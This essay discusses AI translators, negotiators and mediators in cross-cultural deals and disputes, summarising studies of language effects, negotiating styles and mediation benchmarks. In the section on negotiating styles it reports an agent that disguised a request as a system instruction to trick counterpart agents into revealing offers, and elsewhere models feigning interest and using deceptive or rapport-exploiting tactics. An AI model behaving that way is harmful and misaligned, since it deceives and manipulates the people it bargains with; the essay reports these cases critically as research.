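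It also helps to explain why the record exists. Trompenaars describes an American company's representative in Tokyo whose head office sent a 1,100-page contract after four years of talks with a Japanese partner. Trompenaars advised him to say that such contracts were normal in the United States and not meant as an insult, and to ask what the partner would do in his place. The partner asked how long he would stay in Japan, and agreed to sign when he answered, "Until the job is done." An intermediary could similarly say that it prepares a summary after every negotiation, if that is true. It should say this in the opening statement, so that the summary does not look like a reaction to something one party said.

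### Apologies and liability

Some apologies don't admit a mistake, and recording them as if they did can commit someone by accident. *The psychological, computational, and neural foundations of indebtedness* notes that Japanese people often respond to a favour with "Thank you" or "I am sorry", whereas Westerners commonly express gratitude. One translation that Tenzer and colleagues studied softened a disagreement with a phrase meaning roughly "I will be imposing trouble on you, but".

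Suppose a supplier's parts arrive four days late and he apologises. His apology could mean several things, and the translation should keep the meaning he intended.

| What he means | A suitable English version |
|---|---|
| Thanks for the buyer's patience | "Thank you for waiting." |
| Regret, without giving a cause | "We are very sorry for the trouble the delay has caused you." |
| An admission of fault | "We are very sorry. We booked the wrong ship." |
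| An offer to pay | "We are very sorry, and we will pay for the days you lost." |

Machine translation can add to an apology as well as misread it. In one study, a model inserted "my failure to check properly" into an employee's email. The same study included an American employee's apology for sending incorrect data. Japanese writers normally leave out "I", but the model included it when given the two longer prompts. Including it signals that the sender takes full responsibility, which may be appropriate for someone who did send the wrong data, but not for someone who hasn't been shown to be at fault.

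The system can ask the supplier neutrally, "Are you telling her that your company caused the delay, or that you regret the trouble it caused?" It should not add that an admission could cost him money, because a shared translator has promised not to advise either side. Even the neutral question may put him on his guard, which gives him a small advantage. To be fair, the system should ask the buyer the same kind of question when she apologises, and tell both of them beforehand that it will do so.

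If the system removes the buyer's apology to be safe and the supplier receives only "We regret any inconvenience", he may think that she doesn't care about her mistake, and refuse to discuss anything else until she apologises properly. The system can express her regret as warmly in his language as she did in hers, without adding an explanation of the cause or an offer to pay.

The closing record should keep an apology separate from the question of who pays: "The supplier has apologised for the delay. The parties have not agreed on its cause or on who will bear the cost." Courts in different places treat apologies differently, so if the sum is large, each party should ask a lawyer before accepting that wording.

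## Negotiating for one side across a cultural difference

A shared intermediary can record both parties' promises because it serves both. If the buyer brings her own AI negotiator, it works only for her and may withhold some information from the supplier. Suppose the supplier asks for a 20% price rise, and the buyer would accept at most 12% before looking elsewhere. That limit is her reservation price. Her negotiator needs to know it but must keep it from the supplier, who would otherwise ask for exactly 12%.

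If the supplier asks for her limit, the agent can keep it secret by declining to answer, or by offering 6% and giving her reasons. But it can't lie by claiming that 6% is the most her company can pay.

Statements about priorities need the same care. The buyer may not care much when she pays her invoices. If her agent claims that early payment would be a serious problem so that it can later concede the point for something valuable, it has lied about her priorities. *The Price of Thought* (Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models learned to feign interest in things of little value in this way. *LLM Rationalis?*, a comparison of human bargainers with four language models, also reports occasional deceptive tactics by the models. An instruction to "get the best deal" does not prevent this, so the brief should forbid false statements about facts, limits and priorities.

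The supplier also has to know whom the agent works for, especially if he is used to translators who serve both sides. In its first message, the agent could tell him that it is an AI negotiating for the buyer, that it will not reveal her limits or lie to him, and that it may use anything he says to benefit her. Without the last warning, he might explain his cash problems as freely as he would to a mediator.

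### When adaptation becomes manipulation

An agent that knows the supplier's norms can refuse his 20% respectfully, with the right honorifics and a proper explanation. It can also use that knowledge to work out when he finds it hard to refuse. Suppose he comes from a trade in which suppliers defer to senior customers, and he gives way whenever the agent mentions the buyer's director. The agent could mention her in every message. Each statement might be true, but he would be conceding because he thinks it wrong to refuse her, even if the terms are bad for him.

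| What the buyer's agent does | Acceptable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses 20% in formal, apologetic language | Yes | He can judge the refusal on its merits |
| Gives him a day to consult his colleagues | Yes | He gets more freedom to decide |
| Keeps mentioning the director because he defers to her | No | It works by making refusal feel improper |
| Calls him "family" to get a discount while the buyer plans to replace him | No | He would be repaying a loyalty that does not exist |

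Bargaining tactics can be tested the same way as changes of wording, by asking whether the system could disclose them without defeating their purpose. If the agent told the supplier, "I keep mentioning the director because you find it hard to refuse her," the tactic would stop working, so it fails the test.

The test is too strict for some ordinary bargaining. An opening offer of 3% is also less effective if the agent admits that it expects to go higher. But most negotiators know that opening offers are negotiable, so the supplier is unlikely to be deceived. If he seems to treat a first offer as final, the agent should tell him that the offer is negotiable.

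Warmth can be manipulative too. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes "Therapist 2.0", an agent that a contestant entered in a competition between AI negotiators. It was instructed to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to "get every drop of value you can out of this deal". It did well on every measure the article mentions, including the other agents' satisfaction with the negotiation. So a counterpart's satisfaction is weak evidence that they weren't manipulated.

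An agreement carries little moral weight if one side felt unable to refuse, and it may not last. A supplier who said yes out of politeness may deliver late or soon ask to reopen the price. When the supplier suddenly gives way after a mention of rank, the agent can ask, "If this is difficult, would a different quantity or date suit you better?" The buyer might object that her agent owes her every legal advantage, and that many human negotiators would exploit the supplier's deference. But if he accepts the alternative with relief, she has lost a concession she probably could not have relied on.

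### How people find joint gains, and why cultures get in the way

The agent can often do more for the buyer by finding a good trade than by pushing on price. Joint gain is the two sides' total gain from a deal compared with a starting point. Suppose the buyer now pays 60 days after delivery and receives parts once a month. Payment on delivery would be worth $8,000 a year to the supplier, who is short of cash, and cost the buyer $2,000. Weekly deliveries would be worth $9,000 to the buyer and cost the supplier $3,000.

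| Deal | Supplier gains | Buyer gains | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Go halfway on both issues | $2,500 | $3,500 | $6,000 |
| Payment on delivery and weekly deliveries | $5,000 | $7,000 | $12,000 |

Meeting halfway wastes half of what the two sides could have gained, though it looks fair. To find the better deal, each side has to learn what the other cares about most.

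Negotiators learn each other's priorities in at least two ways, according to *Culture and Negotiation* (Brett and Crotty, 2007). Those from low-context cultures such as the United States tend to ask and answer questions. Those from high-context cultures such as Japan tend to infer priorities from the pattern of offers. For example, if a supplier keeps changing the delivery schedule but always includes payment on delivery, an attentive buyer can work out that the supplier needs cash. Both methods produced equally high joint gains when negotiators used their own culture's method well.

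Brett and Okumura (1998), in *Inter and Intra-Cultural Negotiation*, compared simulated negotiations by 30 US-Japanese pairs, 47 American pairs and 18 Japanese pairs. The mixed pairs achieved lower joint gains than either of the other groups and understood less about each other's priorities. Even when they had this information, they were less able to use it to reach a good deal. Another possible cause, according to Brett and Crotty, is that the Japanese participants did not see a good alternative deal as a source of power in the way the Americans did.

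Adopting the other side's style may not be enough to overcome a cultural difference. In a 2001 study by Adair, Okumura and Brett, Japanese negotiators shared information more directly than usual when they faced Americans. These pairs still had lower joint gains than same-culture pairs, and the Americans still failed to understand what the Japanese wanted.

In *The negotiation dance*, Adair and Brett (2005) used a larger sample and a 90-minute task. They recorded 102 pairs from Russia, Japan, Hong Kong and Thailand, 89 from Germany, Israel, Sweden and the United States, and 45 that matched an American with someone from Hong Kong or Japan. They coded how each negotiator responded to the other's moves. Pairs that began exchanging information in the first half did better, whichever method they used. The mixed pairs mostly used questions and answers, but they did not seem able to turn the answers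 into offers, and their joint gains were lower.

The timing of offers may be part of the problem. In a study of 20 American and 20 Japanese pairs that Brett and Crotty describe, early offers went with higher joint gains for the Japanese and lower ones for the Americans. Exchanging information before the first offer went with higher joint gains for the Americans and lower ones for the Japanese. The Japanese seemed to use early offers to gather information, while the Americans seemed to fix on one number after an early offer. A Japanese supplier who opens with a complete proposal may therefore be asking for the buyer's reaction, which an agent could miss if it treats the proposal as a demand.

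These studies used simulated deals, and some of the groups were small. Brett and Crotty also criticise the use of national categories, because managers who choose to work for multinational companies may differ from most people in their country. Some evidence suggests that sharing information matters more than general cultural values. In *Culture and negotiation strategy*, Adair, Brett and colleagues measured five values and norms in six cultures, and report that only norms about sharing information were directly related to joint gains.

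A negotiator's ability to adapt to people from other cultures, called cultural intelligence, also matters. *The culturally intelligent negotiator* (Imai and Gelfand, 2010) measured it in 124 American and East Asian negotiators a week before they negotiated. Higher scores predicted more exchanges of useful information, which predicted higher joint profit. Cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and international experience did not predict better exchanges. The less culturally intelligent partner had more influence on how well a pair exchanged information, so a skilled AI agent may achieve little if the supplier can't follow it.

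An agent can combine the two methods by offering a choice between packages that are worth the same to its principal. In the first package, the buyer gets weekly deliveries and pays on delivery. In the second, she gets weekly deliveries, still pays after 60 days, and adds $2,000 a year to the price. Each is worth $7,000 to her. If the supplier chooses the first, she learns that quick payment is worth more than $2,000 to him without his having to discuss his finances.

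### The same listings in English and Korean

An agent's own bargaining may also change with the language it uses. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) had two copies of Gemini 3.6 Flash negotiate as buyer and seller over 12 American classified listings for items such as cars, phones and furniture. Both agents worked in English or both worked in Korean. The seller either had no special need for money or needed cash quickly. They instructed the buyer to be cooperative or "headstrong", or gave it no persona, which they call neutral.

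With three repetitions, there were 432 negotiations, 430 of them valid. The seller always opened at the listing price, and the agents had up to 16 turns. Each agent had a private target price, which was the same in both languages.

| Negotiations that ended in a deal | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| All buyers | 52.5% | 77.3% |
| Cooperative buyers | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Neutral buyers | 25.0% | 73.6% |
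| Headstrong buyers | 34.0% | 59.7% |

The overall gap of 24.8 points is statistically significant (p = 0.0039 after correcting for multiple tests). It comes entirely from the neutral and headstrong buyers, since cooperative buyers almost always reached a deal in either language.

Eom and Khandwekar put prices on a scale where 0 is the buyer's target and 1 is the seller's. If the buyer wants to pay $800 and the seller wants $1,000, each 0.1 is $20. In this example, buyers' first offers in English and Korean differed by only about $5. Later, sellers negotiating in Korean came down by about $70 more than those negotiating in English, while buyers negotiating in Korean raised their offers by about $17 less. The average agreed price was 0.513 in English and 0.263 in Korean, or about $903 and $853.

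The lower average price in Korean does not show that a buyer would save $50 by switching to Korean, because the averages include only negotiations that ended in a deal, and the two languages produced different deals. Suppose a buyer will pay no more than $810 for a bicycle, and the Korean seller accepts but the English seller refuses. The $810 lowers the Korean average, while the English average leaves the bicycle out. The averages could therefore differ even if every item that sold in both languages had sold for the same price. Some of the English figures are also based on very few deals. Neutral buyers facing a seller in no hurry reached only four deals in English, compared with 18 in Korean.

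The cooperative buyers are a fairer comparison, because they reached a deal in at least 35 of 36 negotiations in every condition. When the seller was in no hurry, they paid about $988 in English and $941 in Korean (0.939 and 0.704). When the seller needed cash, they paid about $950 in English and $886 in Korean (0.751 and 0.428). Selection can explain very little of these gaps, so the Korean-speaking seller seems to have got a worse price in this experiment.

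The cause is less clear. A second model labelled the politeness of each turn, and by its labels Korean sellers softened 11.7% of their face-threatening acts, compared with 3.6% for English sellers. Softer wording might have kept the talks going, but nobody formally checked these labels against human judgments, and the experiment did not test whether softening caused the concessions. Eom and Khandwekar also translated the persona and urgency instructions, so "headstrong" may be a stronger or weaker instruction in Korean than in English.

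Much of the agreement gap also depends on an odd result in English. When the seller was in no hurry, neutral English buyers reached a deal only 11.1% of the time. In most of the failures the buyer walked away, usually within eight turns, because it treated its target price as a hard limit. A prompt that distinguished targets from limits might have produced a much smaller gap.

Eom and Khandwekar repeated the experiment with Qwen3.7 Flash and found weaker effects in the same direction. Agreement rose from 34.7% in English to 48.6% in Korean, a difference of 13.9 points with a confidence interval of 0 to 28.7. The agents spoke English in 12 of the negotiations meant to be in Korean. Sellers again conceded more in Korean, by about $24 on the example scale, compared with $70 for Gemini.

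The buyer and seller always spoke the same language, so the experiment can't show whether the Korean buyer, the Korean seller or the combination made the difference. It also doesn't show what would happen if a Korean supplier's agent met an American buyer's agent through a translator. The listings kept their American locations and dollar prices, and no humans took part, so the results are not evidence about how Koreans bargain.

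### Other languages, other games

*The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found no simple rule that models give way more easily outside English, though results in Korean might have suggested one. The study covered 4,320 games in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati.

| Game | What changed outside English | What did not |
|---|---|---|
| One player proposes how to split a sum, and both get nothing if the other rejects it | Acceptance fell from 93.1% in English to 84.4% in Gujarati and 86.7% in Punjabi | Average payoffs did not differ significantly from English |
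| A buyer and a seller agree a price | Punjabi negotiations took slightly longer | Neither side got a significantly better price |
| Two players exchange resources | They traded about 16% more | Payoffs stayed about the same |

In the first game, agents working in Gujarati and Punjabi were less willing to settle, while those working in Korean were more willing. In the third game, the extra trading left nobody better off, so frequent concessions are not evidence of joint gain.

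In the price game, the choice of model mattered far more than the language. GPT-4o as an English-speaking seller got 19 to 20 units above its minimum price, while GPT-3.5 got less than one. Average differences between languages were about one unit. All four models in the study are now old, so these figures may not hold for current ones. But the gap between models suggests that a small supplier using a free AI agent could get a worse price when negotiating with a large buyer that has a better one.

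Hakimov and colleagues tested newer models in English, German and Italian, using three games that reward cooperation and bargaining. Letting GPT-5 reason before it answered raised its average score from 61.1 to 92.5 out of 100, at almost four times the cost. With reasoning on, it scored 95.2 in English, 94.1 in German and 88.1 in Italian. With reasoning off, its scores in the bargaining game alone were 32.3, 19.6 and 33.8, respectively. An operator who turns reasoning off to save money may therefore lose far more through worse deals.

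The models with downloadable weights usually reasoned in English even when they negotiated in German or Italian. An Italian company checking why its agent made a concession might have to read the reasoning in English, which could miss a nuance in the Italian message. Hakimov and colleagues had each model play against itself, so their scores do not measure how it would negotiate with a weaker opponent.

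### Which negotiating styles succeed

The competition that produced "Therapist 2.0" is the largest test of negotiating styles so far. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2026) reports on 451 agents and 180,098 negotiations. The 278 participants, from more than 40 countries, wrote instructions for agents that bargained over the price of furniture, a rental contract and a job offer. GPT-4.5 scored the instructions for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (firmness in pursuing one's own interests).

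Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. They asked more questions, thanked their counterparts more often and used more positive language. Among completed deals, however, they earned fewer points than cold agents, while dominant agents earned more. As with the Korean prices, counting only completed deals changes the result. For example, an agent that gains $5,000 per deal but closes only 60% of its negotiations averages $3,000 per negotiation, while one that gains $4,000 and closes 90% averages $3,600.

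The overall winner, "NegoMate", worked through its goals, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities before each negotiation. "The Art of the Deal", which was instructed to use ruthless tactics, did poorly because other agents kept walking away.

Another agent was among the best at claiming value for itself because it tricked its counterparts into revealing the offers they planned to make. It disguised its request as a system instruction and falsely promised that it would not see the answers. This breaks the duty of honesty as clearly as lying about a price does. The agent ranked in the bottom 12% for counterpart satisfaction.

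The case for warmth may be weaker with the supplier than between these agents. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other is cold. A supplier close to bankruptcy is in that position, so the buyer's agent might lose nothing by bullying him. The rule against exploiting his deference therefore can't depend on the claim that kindness benefits the buyer.

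The competition also covered only single encounters, whereas the supplier and the buyer hope to deal with each other for years. It did not compare languages or cultures, and its agents date from February 2025. Models have since become much better negotiators. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found in *PieArena* that a GPT-5 agent matched or beat trained business-school students in cases from an MBA course. That result undercuts the conclusion of *LLM Rationalis?* that better models do not negotiate better. It also makes manipulation a more serious worry, because a more skilful agent can exploit a supplier's norms more effectively.

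### Choices for the builder

Anyone building a negotiator for the buyer should set its limits in numbers. In the English negotiations, headstrong buyers who did reach a deal actually paid more on average than neutral ones, so the word "headstrong" was a poor guide to price even before anyone translated it. (There were few such deals, and selection affects this comparison too.)

| Instead of | The brief could specify |
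|---|---|
| "Be firm on price" | Open at a 3% rise, aim for 6% and never go above 12% |
| "Concede slowly" | Raise the offer by at most 1.5 points at a time |
| "Try not to lose the deal" | Ask the buyer before ending the talks |

The brief should also label each number as an opening offer, a target or a limit, because many English buyers walked away at their targets. Numbers alone won't make an agent behave the same way in every language. Eom and Khandwekar's agents had the same target prices in English and Korean but made different concessions. Ordinary software should therefore check each offer and block any that breaks the limits.

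It also helps to have one component decide what to offer and a language model then write the message in a style that suits the supplier. The model can add an apology or an honorific without raising the price by two points. If the model never receives the buyer's 12% limit, the supplier can't extract it with a trick question. Hakimov and colleagues cite earlier work in which a similar design substantially improved both the share of completed deals and the profit.

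The separation creates a problem, because the component that makes the offers needs information from the conversation. If the supplier writes that quick payment "would be a great help", a person or a model must estimate what he would give up for it. A model that takes polite understatement literally will estimate too low. The agent can check its estimate by offering him a choice of packages, and the operator should review a sample of these estimates in each language.

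Finally, the operator should log every concession by language, including those in negotiations that failed. The log should include both sides' opening offers, each later move, the final gap, who walked away and the agreed price, if any. A company that logs only agreed prices might be pleased with its Korean results without noticing that its sellers concede more in Korean. It should also investigate if its agent regularly gets larger concessions from people who use one language, even though the company profits from them. Real deals differ in many ways besides language, so the operator will need to rerun the same case with the languages swapped.

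## Mediating a dispute between both sides

Suppose a woman invites her relatives to dinner every Saturday, and they stay until one in the morning. A nurse in the flat below starts work at six on Sundays. The neighbours grew up in different countries and share no language, and after a month of angry notes they agree to try an AI system. A translator would give each an accurate version of the other's complaints. A mediator also decides when to speak, and can reframe the argument or propose terms that neither neighbour has thought of. For example, it could move the discussion from whether the host is selfish to what should happen after ten o'clock.

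These extra powers make it easier to push people into an agreement. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) describes a common view of mediation, in which the mediator stays neutral and helps both sides settle voluntarily. The system should therefore explain in its opening statement that it may suggest terms, and that either neighbour can reject them or stop at any time.

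Disputes also tend to be harder to settle than deals. Hale, Rakshit and colleagues (2025) point out in *KODIS* that people making a deal hope to gain something and can usually find another partner, whereas people in a dispute are responding to a past wrong and can't easily leave the relationship. Anger can win concessions in a deal, but in a dispute it tends to provoke more anger.

### Whose face people protect

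The communication scholar Stella Ting-Toomey proposed face-negotiation theory in 1985 to explain why people from different cultures handle conflict differently. In her theory, everyone cares about face, but people differ in whose face they try hardest to protect. She predicted that individualist cultures encourage concern for one's own face, that collectivist cultures encourage concern for the other person's, and that each concern leads to a different style of handling conflict.

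| Main concern | Expected style | What the nurse might do |
|---|---|---|
| Her own face | Dominating | Insist that the dinners end at ten |
| The host's face | Avoiding | Say that the noise doesn't matter |
| Both | Integrating | Suggest a talk about what each of them needs |

*Face Concerns in Interpersonal Conflict* (Oetzel and Ting-Toomey, 2003) tested face-negotiation theory by asking 768 people in China, Germany, Japan and the United States to describe a conflict. People who cared more about their own face reported more dominating behaviour. Those who cared more about the other person's face reported more avoiding, but also more integrating. An earlier study of five cultures, *Culture, Face Maintenance, and Styles of Handling Interpersonal Conflict*, found that Americans used a dominating style more than Japanese and Koreans did.

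These results rest on self-reports, and Oetzel, Garcia and Ting-Toomey (2008) acknowledge in *An analysis of the relationships among face concerns and facework behaviors* that such reports are open to self-serving bias. According to the textbook *A First Look*, the four-nation research also linked concern for one's own face to defending oneself and to aggression, but did not find the predicted link to expressing emotion. A mediator may therefore be wrong to read an angry message as a sign of wounded pride.

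The same research associated concern for the other person's face with giving in, pretending there is no conflict, and seeking help from a third party. So the nurse may have asked for a mediator to spare the host a confrontation, while the host may see the request as an escalation. And if the nurse tells the host everything is fine now, she may only be avoiding a quarrel. A mediator can allow for this by first talking to each of them privately, where they lose less face by conceding a point or admitting a grievance.

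### Anger and deadlock in KODIS

Hale, Rakshit and colleagues built KODIS, a collection of simulated disputes, to study how conflicts escalate within and between cultures. They recruited 4,061 people from more than 75 countries. In each dispute, one person played a buyer who had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believed the wrong one had arrived. The other played a seller who had been told the listing was accurate and all sales were final. The two argued by text about a refund, the bad reviews they had posted of each other, and apologies. Each could earn a bonus based on what they cared about most.

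About 18% of the disputes ended with someone walking away, compared with 3.5% in a similar collection of deals. Buyers usually started out angrier than sellers. In the disputes that failed, the seller replied angrily and the buyer grew angrier, while in those that succeeded, the seller didn't reply angrily and the buyer calmed down. This suggests that the host's first reply to an angry note matters a great deal. It doesn't prove that her anger would cause the failure, because a buyer who was impossible to please could have caused both the seller's anger and the failure.

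Participants also answered questions that distinguish three kinds of culture. In a dignity culture, people treat their worth as their own and can dismiss an insult. In an honour culture, people have to defend their worth when insulted. In a face culture, a person's worth is conferred by others, so an insult damages it, but retaliating would damage it further. These are tendencies, and the warnings about national averages apply to them too.

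KODIS is less multicultural than its number of countries suggests. The published counts imply 1,656 disputes between two humans, of which 826 were between two Americans and only 341 between people from different countries. In another 749 disputes, GPT-4 played one side. The researchers also used GPT-4o to label the emotions in each message, then trained a statistical model on American pairs to predict from those labels how satisfied people felt. The model explained about 24% of the variation in satisfaction among other American pairs, 14% among Mexican pairs and 5% among South African pairs. Either GPT-4o misread the Mexicans' and South Africans' emotions or those emotions affected satisfaction differently, and the researchers could not tell which. An AI mediator that steps in when it detects anger could also misread anger, or its effect, in some cultures.

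### AI mediators compared with novices

In *Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?*, Hale, Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 read KODIS disputes and rate, from 1 to 10, how much a mediator was needed at each point. Its ratings averaged 5.5 in disputes that later failed and 3.2 in those that succeeded. They then showed 106 people an intervention by GPT-4 and one by a human novice, and 71 preferred GPT-4's while 35 preferred the human's. The people in the disputes never received either message, so the comparison tested only how good the messages looked to outsiders.

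In a second study, human novices joined 98 live disputes as mediators. The parties settled 81% of the time when the novice spoke and 77% when the novice stayed silent, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4o later marked where it would have spoken. In the half of the disputes where the novice's timing was closest to GPT-4o's, 11% failed, compared with 29% in the other half. Calm disputes may explain some of this gap, because both mediators have little reason to speak in them, so their timing matches and the parties settle anyway.

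Hale and Gratch tested a model as a live mediator. In every dispute, a human played the seller and GPT-4o played an angry buyer. GPT-5 mediated some disputes, a human novice mediated others, and the rest had no mediator. Both kinds of mediator could see what each side cared about most.

| | No mediator | Human novice | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of disputes | 59 | 50 | 55 |
| Ended with someone walking away | 54.2% | 58.0% | 47.3% |
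| Share of chances to speak used to suggest a trade | | 7% | 38% |

The differences in failure rate are not statistically significant (p = 0.53), so the experiment does not show that GPT-5 helps people settle. GPT-5 did suggest far more trades. One novice told the parties that both would have to make some compromises, whereas GPT-5 offered specific packages, such as a full refund if the buyer returned the item and paid the postage. When the two sides wanted different things, the disputes GPT-5 mediated also tended to produce more total value than those the novices mediated, though this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056).

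The negative emotion sellers expressed fell from an average of 0.24 before GPT-5's messages to 0.18 after them, on a scale from 0 to 1. There was no significant drop in the unmediated disputes at the points where the AI would have stepped in, which suggests that the fall was not just tempers cooling by themselves, as they often do after a peak. A model labelled the emotions, and its labels agreed moderately with people's judgments of anger but hardly at all with their judgments of fear or sadness. It is also unclear how much a mediator should try to calm people, since Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators encouraged people to express their emotions freely.

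All the participants lived in the United States, the human mediators were untrained, and each dispute had only one human party. Hale and Gratch warn that a model with a Western perspective could make disputes between cultures worse.

### CC-Mediation and Bennett's six stages

*CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models directly on cultural disputes, using the six stages of intercultural sensitivity that Milton Bennett proposed in 1986. In the first three stages, which Bennett called ethnocentric, people judge others by their own culture, while in the last three they see it as one among several. Lee and colleagues numbered the stages from 0 to 5 and gave the mediator a different task for each of the first three.

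| Stage | How the speaker treats a cultural difference | What the mediator should do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Denial | Does not notice it, or brushes it aside | Draw attention to it with an easy, curious question |
| 1. Defense | Sees it as a threat, "us" against "them" | Point to shared concerns and avoid contrasts |
| 2. Minimization | Claims that deep down everyone is the same | Ask both speakers about their own customs |
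| 3. Acceptance | Recognises it as real and equally valid | |
| 4. Adaptation | Can see the issue from inside the other culture | |
| 5. Integration | Moves easily between several cultures | |

The tasks differ because a question that helps at one stage can do harm at another. Asking "What do you both care about?" may calm someone who is defending her culture, but it would confirm someone else's belief that all cultures want the same things.

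Lee and colleagues created 1,661 dialogues of about ten turns each, in English, with GPT-4o-mini playing both speakers:

1. Two characters from different countries chat about something neutral, such as a gift for a friend.
2. At a chosen turn, a hidden instruction makes one of them express a disagreement in the style of Denial, Defense or Minimization.
3. A mediator speaks once, and the two characters continue.
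4. A model assigns a stage to each later turn.

In one dialogue, Ryan from Cyprus thinks neighbours who drink heavily liven up a building. Mia from Singapore replies, "No, that's not how it works," and calls such behaviour immature. The mediator observes that both want a good home for their friend and asks what makes a good neighbour. Afterwards, Mia still objects to heavy drinking, but she gives her reasons without scolding Ryan, and the labels change from Defense to Acceptance.

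### Two ways to score a mediator

The first metric, trajectory AUC, measures how far the speaker moves and how long the change lasts. Suppose Mia starts at Defense, and her stages over four later turns are as follows.

| | Before | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Progress since the start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The metric is the area under the line of progress, with the length of the whole period set to 1. The averages of neighbouring values are 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 2, so the area is 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. If she had jumped to Acceptance at once and then fallen back to Defense for the remaining turns, the area would be only 0.5.

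In theory, scores can range from −5 to 5. But the labelling model assigned Adaptation to only 23 turns and Integration to none, so in practice a speaker who starts at Defense can gain at most about 2 points, and one who starts at Minimization about 1.

The other metric, the signed Wasserstein-1 distance, uses the labelling model's uncertainty. Suppose that before the mediator speaks, the model gives an 80% probability to Defense and 20% to Minimization. Afterwards it gives 20% to Defense, 30% to Minimization and 50% to Acceptance. The metric adds up the probability that has to cross each boundary between stages:

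W₁ = ± Σ |F_before(i) − F_after(i)|

F(i) is the probability of being at stage i or below. For Defense it falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and for Minimization from 1 to 0.5, so the distance is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. The sign is positive because the average stage rose from 1.2 to 2.3.

That sign can mislead. If a speaker starts with a 100% probability of Minimization and ends with a 40% probability of Defense and 60% of Acceptance, the distance is 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.0. The average rises only from 2 to 2.2, yet the mediator scores +1.0, nearly as much as in the clear improvement above.

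### What the models could and could not do

Lee and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models have since overtaken all six. In each of the 158 test dialogues, each model had to pick which of six possible turns was the right one for a mediator to speak. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. In a separate test, each model wrote a message for the correct turn, with or without a description of the stage and its task.

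| Model | Picked the right turn | Trajectory AUC without guidance | Trajectory AUC with guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 11.3% | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.7% | 1.28 | 1.48 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22.0% | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7% | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.3% | 1.44 | 1.54 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 35.8% | 1.25 | 1.45 |

Five of the six models usually spoke too early, and the researchers conclude that these models chose early turns out of habit. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered accuracy for five of the six. However, that version showed the dialogue one turn at a time, so a model could choose a turn before seeing the later ones.

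Some of the choices to step in early look reasonable. In another dialogue, two students, Kelly and Omar, disagree from the third turn about whether making one's parents proud should matter. The "right" moment to step in is the eighth turn, because the hidden instruction took effect there. A human mediator might well have spoken sooner, particularly under a rule that weighs the harm of waiting against the harm of interrupting needlessly.

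Lee and colleagues then trained the three smallest models on the other 1,503 dialogues, and their timing accuracy rose to between 91.8% and 98.1%. The two larger models also wrote messages that fitted the stage much better. Part of the timing gain may come from learning set phrases, which the hidden instructions required for some stages. The researchers also checked whether the models had memorised particular scenarios. With new scenario texts, the two larger models still got about 97% right. With countries absent from their training, they got 79% and 84%, and the quality of their messages fell to about 2 out of 5. An operator should therefore not assume that a mediator trained on some cultures will work for others.

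People agreed with about 73% of the stage labels, and with the metrics on which of two mediations was better 72% of the time. Both rates are clearly better than chance, but a label would be weak evidence that a particular person has changed her mind.

### Whether acceptance is a neutral goal

CC-Mediation counts a mediation as successful if the speaker who received the hidden instruction moves towards accepting the other speaker's culture as equally valid. In the dialogue about drinking, that speaker is Mia, and nobody scores the mediator on whether Ryan takes noise more seriously. In a real dispute, a mediator with this goal would have to decide whose attitude was the problem, and it would probably choose whoever sounded angrier, which would be the nurse if she had lost a month of sleep.

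The stages also contain a moral view. Someone who says certain values are universal is at Minimization, below someone who thinks both sides' values are valid. Many moral objectivists would reject that ranking, and so would a campaigner against forced marriage. A mediator can give both parties equal time and the same chance to refuse a proposal without telling either party that the other's norm is as good as their own.

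Apparent acceptance may also be politeness. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics record what a speaker expresses, which may reflect face-saving or a wish to avoid conflict. The problem could be worst with people who, in the terms of face-negotiation theory, protect the other person's face. Such a person might tell the mediator that she respects her neighbour's customs just to end an embarrassing conversation, and the mediator would score well. In a check by human raters, the trajectory scores correlated at 0.64 with whether the raters would come to see the other culture as valid, but at only 0.37 with whether the intervention had helped the speakers understand each other.

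Sometimes one side is right. If the lease bans loud music after eleven and the host plays it until one, the nurse is right about the lease, and teaching her to appreciate late dinners would amount to talking her out of her rights. The mediator should tell both of them what the lease requires and let her decide whether to insist on it. If the music comes from another flat, the host is right and has done nothing she needs to accept. A mediator cannot earn credit in CC-Mediation for helping someone discover a mistake, because the simulated speakers had instructions never to change their values or say that the other had convinced them.

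Lee and colleagues reply to some of these worries. They apply the stages to individual remarks, not to people, so one defensive sentence does not make Mia an intolerant person. They also write that nobody should use the stages to engineer compliance or suppress legitimate disagreement by calling it ethnocentric, and they ask anyone who uses the data to change the views of people who are unaware of it to disclose that use. Mia's dialogue partly supports them, since she reached Acceptance while keeping her opinion. These rules are sensible for users, but a model trained to raise the score cannot distinguish a legitimate objection from an ethnocentric one. The benchmark is more useful for practising how to calm a dispute than for deciding what a mediator should aim for.

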